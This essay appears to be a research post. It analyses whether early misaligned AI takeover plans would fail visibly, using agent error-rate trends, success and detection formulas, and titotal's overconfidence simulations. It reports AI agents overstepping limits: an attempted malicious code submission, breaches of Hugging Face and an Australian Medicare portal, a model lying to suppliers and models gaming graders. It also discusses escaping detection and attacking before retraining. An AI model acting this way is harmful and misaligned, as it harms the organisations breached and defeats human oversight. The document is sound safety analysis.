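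The blogger Zvi describes something similar in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, and he also suspects that the model pleases automatic graders at the user's expense, which would be a different problem from missing knowledge.

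The best test so far comes from real work inside OpenAI, whose *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents completed research tasks on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied a lot by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 35% for launching them. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures like these show that real work is messier than METR's tests and that the gap is growing.

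Naam is right about the size of the gap, but how fast the horizon grew depends on the success rate used. A rough calculation that fits METR's curve to OpenAI's figures, taking each group of tasks at its midpoint, puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is one doubling every five months, only a little slower than in METR's tests. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% values are much less certain because they lie outside the range of the data, but they agree with Naam's finding that this horizon grew far more slowly than forecasters had projected.

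This pattern could arise if agents were learning to do harder work but kept failing a minority of short tasks. Missing project knowledge would be a plausible cause, since even a short task can depend on a fact that only a colleague knows, but OpenAI's figures don't include the reasons for failure.

The overall gap, from 2.2 hours to a working week, is roughly 18-fold, and METR's outside contractors took up to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's staff estimated how long the tasks would take someone already familiar with the company's systems, lack of context could account for most of the gap, but only if its effect is at the top of METR's range. Differences in scoring and in the kind of work probably account for some of the gap too.

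A fourfold rise in the time horizon therefore probably doesn't mean a fourfold fall in situational blunders, though the two are related. An agent that can search a large project for the right detail has one of the abilities needed to run a shop. But it may not use that ability there, since agents often don't search documentation even when it contains the answer.

### Why hours and dollars don't share a scale

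Scores in simulated businesses have risen more slowly and much less evenly than task horizons. The best balance on Vending-Bench 2 rose by 46% between November 2025 and February 2026. Over roughly the same months, the 50% horizon of Anthropic's models grew about 2.5 times, from 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026) to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. METR revised its tasks in between, which may account for part of that growth. By July, the best balance had risen by another 39%, while a horizon doubling every four months would have grown about 2.4 times. Balances also fell sharply from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

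The growth rate of a bank balance depends on arbitrary choices in the simulation, so we can't use it to conclude that business sense improves at some fraction of the speed of coding skill. If Andon Labs had started each agent with $5,000 instead of $500, and the agents had traded in exactly the same way, the record balance would have gone from $9,978 to $15,682 between November and July. That is a rise of 57%, compared with 104% in the published scores. Task lengths measured in hours don't have this problem, because their zero point isn't arbitrary.

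A balance also has a ceiling, because simulated customers buy only so many drinks, so scores would have to level off eventually even if agents kept improving. METR, by contrast, can add longer tasks when agents outgrow the old ones, as it did in November. But hours of human time aren't a uniform scale of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found a noticeable kink between 2 and 30 minutes, so doubling the human time doesn't always make a task harder for an AI by the same amount.

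Andon Labs fixes the length of the task at a year and scores the amount earned, while METR varies the length and counts only whether the agent finished. An agent that loses $9,000 to a fraudster in March and trades well afterwards would end up with a lower balance under Andon Labs' measure, but would fail under METR's.

Researchers could still use time as a common measure if they measured how long agents run before blundering. They could record the simulated day on which each agent first paid a fraudulent supplier. The number of days that half of the runs lasted without such a mistake would be a horizon for that mistake, and researchers could compare its doubling time with METR's. As with a count of scam payments, they would need to adjust it for how often each agent dealt with fraudsters.

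## Is the decline fast enough to weaken the claim that early plans would fail visibly?

The decline is probably fast enough to weaken the claim for plans that need only facts anyone can look up. If agents' errors about such facts halve every four months, a plan that fails nine times in ten could become one that succeeds nine times in ten within about 18 months. Agents have made less progress with facts that people are hiding from them, and nobody has measured the error rate that would settle the question. People may also not promptly notice what an agent has done, a weakness in the claim that has little to do with blunders. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal, and OpenAI found out only in August.

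### Plans still depend on facts

The claim's first premise, that plans depend on local facts, is as true as it was in 2025. A better model still needs the supplier's price before it can quote for a metal cube. Some facts are out of reach for even the cleverest planner. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues this from chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would therefore extend a forecast by only about four bounces.

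No trend in AI capability will remove that limit, but a planner can often work around it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a commenter pointed out that a system asked to solve problems would come up with plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. A shopkeeper who orders a little ice cream each week and checks what is left can manage without a long-range weather forecast. Some large plans may not have a version like this. For example, a plan to take something people want to keep depends on how they react, and they may react to its first step.

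The second premise is that intelligence alone does not supply facts. In documentation tests by Xu and colleagues, agents rarely looked up an available answer until someone told them to, which partly supports the premise. A lack of facts therefore offers protection only from an AI that has no tools or doesn't think to use them.

### How many facts would an early AI lack?

The trends matter most for the third premise, that an early misaligned AI will lack many of the facts it needs. An AI that lacks facts can still act on good information if it notices what it doesn't know. Suppose a plan needs 50 facts and the AI starts without 20 of them. If it overlooks a quarter of those gaps, roughly what GPT-6 Astra's score on HiL-Bench implies, it makes 5 guesses. If all 5 are wrong, its error rate is 10% per fact. An AI that started with the same knowledge but overlooked only one gap in twenty would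 have an error rate of 2%.

Optimists can reply that coding requirements and shop prices are the easy cases. Nobody writes down how a particular clerk responds to a strange request, and people hide other facts on purpose. Claudius largely stopped selling below cost but still accepted false claims. Opponents also adapt, as the newsroom's reporters did when they turned to forged documents.

Progress has also reversed, as Andon Labs found when Claude Opus 4.8 proved easier to cheat than Opus 4.7. This is less reassuring than it seems, because Opus 4.7 was also the one that lied to suppliers. If dishonest models are typically harder to cheat, a misaligned AI would make fewer of these mistakes than a well-behaved one of the same generation. Two models are little evidence for this, though, and Claude Fable 5 was dishonest but still earned less than Opus 4.7.

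People can adapt only to tricks they have seen. A newsroom that spots a forged board meeting will watch for the next one, but a government department that never learns of a break-in has no reason to change anything.

### A plan that rests on fifty facts

The fourth premise is that missing facts will make the AI's plans fail. How often they fail depends heavily on the error rate. Suppose a plan requires 50 independent facts, the AI is wrong about each with probability *e*, and a single error makes the plan fail. The plan then succeeds with probability (1 − *e*)⁵⁰.

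| Error rate per fact (*e*) | Chance of success | Time to fall from 5%, if *e* halves every four months | Time to fall from 5%, if *e* halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | – | – |
| 1% | 61% | 9 months | 2.3 years |
| 0.5% | 78% | 13 months | 3.3 years |

Nobody has measured *e* for a real plan, or how fast it halves. The four-month figure is the doubling time of METR's task horizons, used here as a stand-in, and the yearly figure is only a slower pace for comparison. If *e* is now 20% rather than 5%, everything in the table happens two halvings later.

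Wider plans need more facts, as the optimists point out. This delays success but doesn't slow the eventual shift from likely failure to likely success. Going from a 10% chance of success to a 90% chance takes about 4.4 halvings, whether the plan rests on 50 facts or 500. That is about 18 months at the faster pace and 4.4 years at the slower one. A plan that rests on ten times as many facts reaches the same chance of success 3.3 halvings later, a delay of 13 months or 3.3 years.

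Hidden facts could strengthen the optimists' case much more. Suppose five of the 50 facts are hidden, and the AI has a 20% chance of being wrong about each of them and never improves. Even if it gets the other 45 facts right, the plan can succeed at most 33% of the time (0.8⁵). With twenty hidden facts, the limit is about 1%. But an AI with several plans to choose from would prefer one that needed only one hidden fact, which could succeed up to 80% of the time.

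The least realistic assumption is that one error ruins everything. A shop agent can place a small trial order before a large one, and can often fix mistakes afterwards. An AI that is wrong about 5% of its facts but fixes four out of five errors in time does as well as one that is wrong about 1% of its facts and fixes none of its errors. Checking is riskier for an AI planning in secret than for a shop agent, because each test gives people a chance to notice what the AI is doing.

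An AI may also try more than once. Let *p* be its chance of success on one attempt and *v* the chance that people notice a failure and shut the AI down. If they don't notice, it starts again. Its chance of eventually succeeding is then

p / (p + (1 − p)v)

which gives the following results for the fifty-fact plan.

| Error rate per fact | Every failure noticed | Half of failures noticed | One failure in ten noticed |
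|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 14% | 45% |
| 1% | 61% | 75% | 94% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 88% | 97% |

An AI with a 5% error rate is therefore far more dangerous where people miss most failures. If the AI lacks the same fact each time, it will fail in the same way, so the figures overstate the benefit of trying again. Repeated attempts at METR's tasks often had the same outcome, which suggests that this would be common. But some failures reveal the missing fact, as when an order is rejected because the account number was wrong, and the next attempt is then more likely to succeed than the first.

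### Would an overconfident AI attack first?

The best argument that failures would come early requires only one AI that badly overrates itself, even if most AIs aren't ignorant. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) names this idea after a video-game player who charges in before his team is ready and gets everyone killed. In its simplest simulation, a thousand hostile AIs each estimate how many years of preparation would give them an 80% chance of victory. The right answer is ten years, and their estimates are scattered around it with a standard deviation of two years. The AI with the lowest estimate attacks first, most often after about 3.8 years, which warns people about the rest.

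With only ten hostile AIs, the first attack most often came after about 7.5 years, which was still too early. With three, the first attack had a reasonable chance of coming on time. titotal presented these simulations as illustrations rather than forecasts.

The simulations measure how early an attack comes, not whether it fails. This matters if AIs get better at judging their own chances. The lowest of a thousand guesses is, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations below the mean, so if the standard deviation fell from two years to six months, the first attack would come after about 8.4 years. An AI that had done most of its preparation by then might well win.

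The simulation also treats every guess as independent. A thousand copies of one model would share most of its misjudgements, so their guesses would count as far fewer than a thousand independent ones. Similarly, Claudius and its AI chief executive shared the same weaknesses. titotal suggested counting successive versions of a model as separate AIs, which is more reasonable but gives far fewer AIs.

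titotal also found conditions under which the AIs win. In one simulation, developers release new AIs over 50 years. The preparation time an AI needs falls from 100 years to 1, and the standard deviation of the guesses falls from 10 years to 0.1. Even the most overconfident early AIs then plan to wait so long that later, more accurate ones act before them. When titotal lowered the initial preparation time to 70 years, the first attack was premature again. In general, the AIs won if capability improved quickly and the early errors weren't too large.

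titotal thought that combination unlikely. Quick improvement looks more plausible now than it did in January 2024, when titotal was writing. But the early errors may well be large. On web research, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' confidence barely distinguished their successes from their failures, and newer models were no better. An AI that can't tell its good plans from its bad ones will probably start some bad ones.

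Pessimists reply that an AI may learn to judge its chances and hide its aims before it becomes able to take over. If so, it won't attack too early, even if every ability improves smoothly, and developers may get no warning. *Preparing for a warning shot* suggests that an AI might not wait, because developers often retrain and replace their models. A model that expects to lose its goals before it is strong enough to win may make a clumsy attempt while it still can.

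The shops provide only slight evidence about patience. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Petersson of Andon Labs said AI agents still often fail to act without a direct prompt. Luna warned an employee about lateness for months and did nothing more until someone asked. An AI like that seems unlikely to rush into an attack, but also unlikely to pursue a plan of its own for years.

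*What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* argues that the range of capability in which an AI could frighten people but still fail at a takeover is very narrow. A commenter thought this plausible if the AI had to take over a country to frighten anyone, but not if killing or scaring a lot of people was enough. In the summer of 2026, AI agents alarmed several governments without coming anywhere near a takeover, which supports the commenter's view.

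### Three incidents in the summer of 2026

The agents in these incidents were working on tasks researchers had given them and went beyond what the researchers intended. None is known to have had a secret plan of its own. The incidents still help test the claim, because titotal also expected warnings from AIs without hostile aims.

| Incident | Result | When people found out |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), 25–28 July | A maintainer rejected malicious code | AISI noticed on 28 July |
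| Hugging Face, from 11 July | Agents got in and took private code | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible |
| Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | An agent read non-public data | OpenAI knew by 12 August; Australian officials saw its email on 11 September |

AISI gave several models a security challenge, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, and the maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

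This plan failed and people noticed, as the claim predicts. But it seems to have failed because a person was careful, and it is hard to name a fact the agent lacked that would have changed the result. AISI was not monitoring the tests as they ran. It noticed because its general security monitoring raised an alert, up to three days after the activity began. It also judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

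These cases do not show whether models are steadily getting better at understanding their circumstances. Some vending agents worked out that they were in a simulation, but AISI could not be sure when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and downloaded four private code repositories, so the intrusion was not a failed plan. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. It then announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible. Five days after that announcement, OpenAI admitted its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach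 of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

This is some comfort to optimists, because fewer blunders would not remove warnings of this sort. The agents succeeded and people still found out, because the victim was watching and the agents could do only limited damage. The headline of the Axios report is less comforting, because it means OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier and the breach still happened.

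Of the three cases, the Medicare one counts most against the fifth premise, that people notice failures and respond in time. An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The timeline records no response to that failure, and the agent moved on to the next website, where it succeeded.

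OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later, after a review of old test and training runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox for tips from the public. Staff found the email the following afternoon, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent read patient records.

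At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the breach "not super-sophisticated". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed it might never have come to light without the company's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government is investigating why its own systems missed the intrusion. So even an unsophisticated intrusion can stay hidden if the victim isn't looking for it.

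Visibility can improve quickly, though. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon told the hearing OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this had let it alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. The Medicare notification had taken almost twelve weeks. In the earlier formula, this raises *v*, which could offset some of the fall in *e*. But it works only when the developer is watching its own model and chooses to tell people, so it would do little about an AI running on someone else's computers.

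The known incidents also exclude any that nobody has found. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving misaligned agents. Many of those organisations may not have known about the incidents until then. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company was still reviewing tests going back to November 2025.

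People also have to respond in time. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists timeliness among the qualities of a useful warning, and adds that people can fail to notice a danger that grows gradually. Australia set up a task force, ordered a review, and may introduce an AI safety law in 2027. If errors halve every four months, the fifty-fact plan that started with an 8% chance of success would have a 73% chance after a year, or three halvings. If errors halve yearly, its chance would be only 28%, which leaves much more time for a law to work.

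Pessimists don't rule out warnings. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says it is hard to predict whether they will come and argues that people are not prepared to make full use of them. One reason it gives is that developers grow AI systems rather than build them piece by piece, so nobody can analyse in detail what went wrong inside an AI's mind. The 2026 incidents only partly support this argument. AISI tightened its controls and OpenAI added monitoring without that kind of analysis, but both measures limit what an agent can do without explaining why it does it.

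### From shopkeepers to planners with other goals

Many of the shop agents' worst decisions came from trying to help the people around them. Claudius gave discounts because customers asked for them. An AI whose goals conflict with its customers' interests would have less reason to do this, so we can infer little from Claudius's discounts about how often such an AI would blunder.

The shop agents also couldn't choose when to act. They had to answer customers who asked for a price, and Mona had to run its café whether or not it knew about the stove. A planner with its own goals could wait until it had more of the facts, or drop any plan that depended on a fact it couldn't get. In the fifty-fact model, an AI that waits until it has checked most of its facts starts with a much lower *e* than its record in a shop would suggest. But its developers may replace it while it waits.

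In other ways, running the shops seems easier than carrying out a secret plan would be. Anthropic's staff and Luna's clerks made up for some of the agents' shortcomings, whereas a misaligned AI would have to find accomplices and persuade them to keep quiet.

The skills that transfer best are probably the general ones, such as searching well and noticing that a fact is missing. They work the same way whatever the goal, so the improvement on HiL-Bench is more relevant than the shop's profits to the claim that early plans would fail visibly. Asking questions transfers less well, because the simulated colleague on HiL-Bench doesn't question the agent's motives. A real employee might report an AI that asked how to switch off the security cameras.

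Researchers could measure some of this in a sealed simulation by giving an agent a goal that its simulated colleagues oppose and letting it choose when to act. They would record how often it acts too early, which facts it got wrong, and whether the colleagues noticed. Running the same test on successive models would give the first direct estimate of *e* and of how fast it is falling. The estimate would still be uncertain, because an agent told to pursue a goal may behave differently from one that developed the goal by itself, and a capable agent may realise that the colleagues aren't real.
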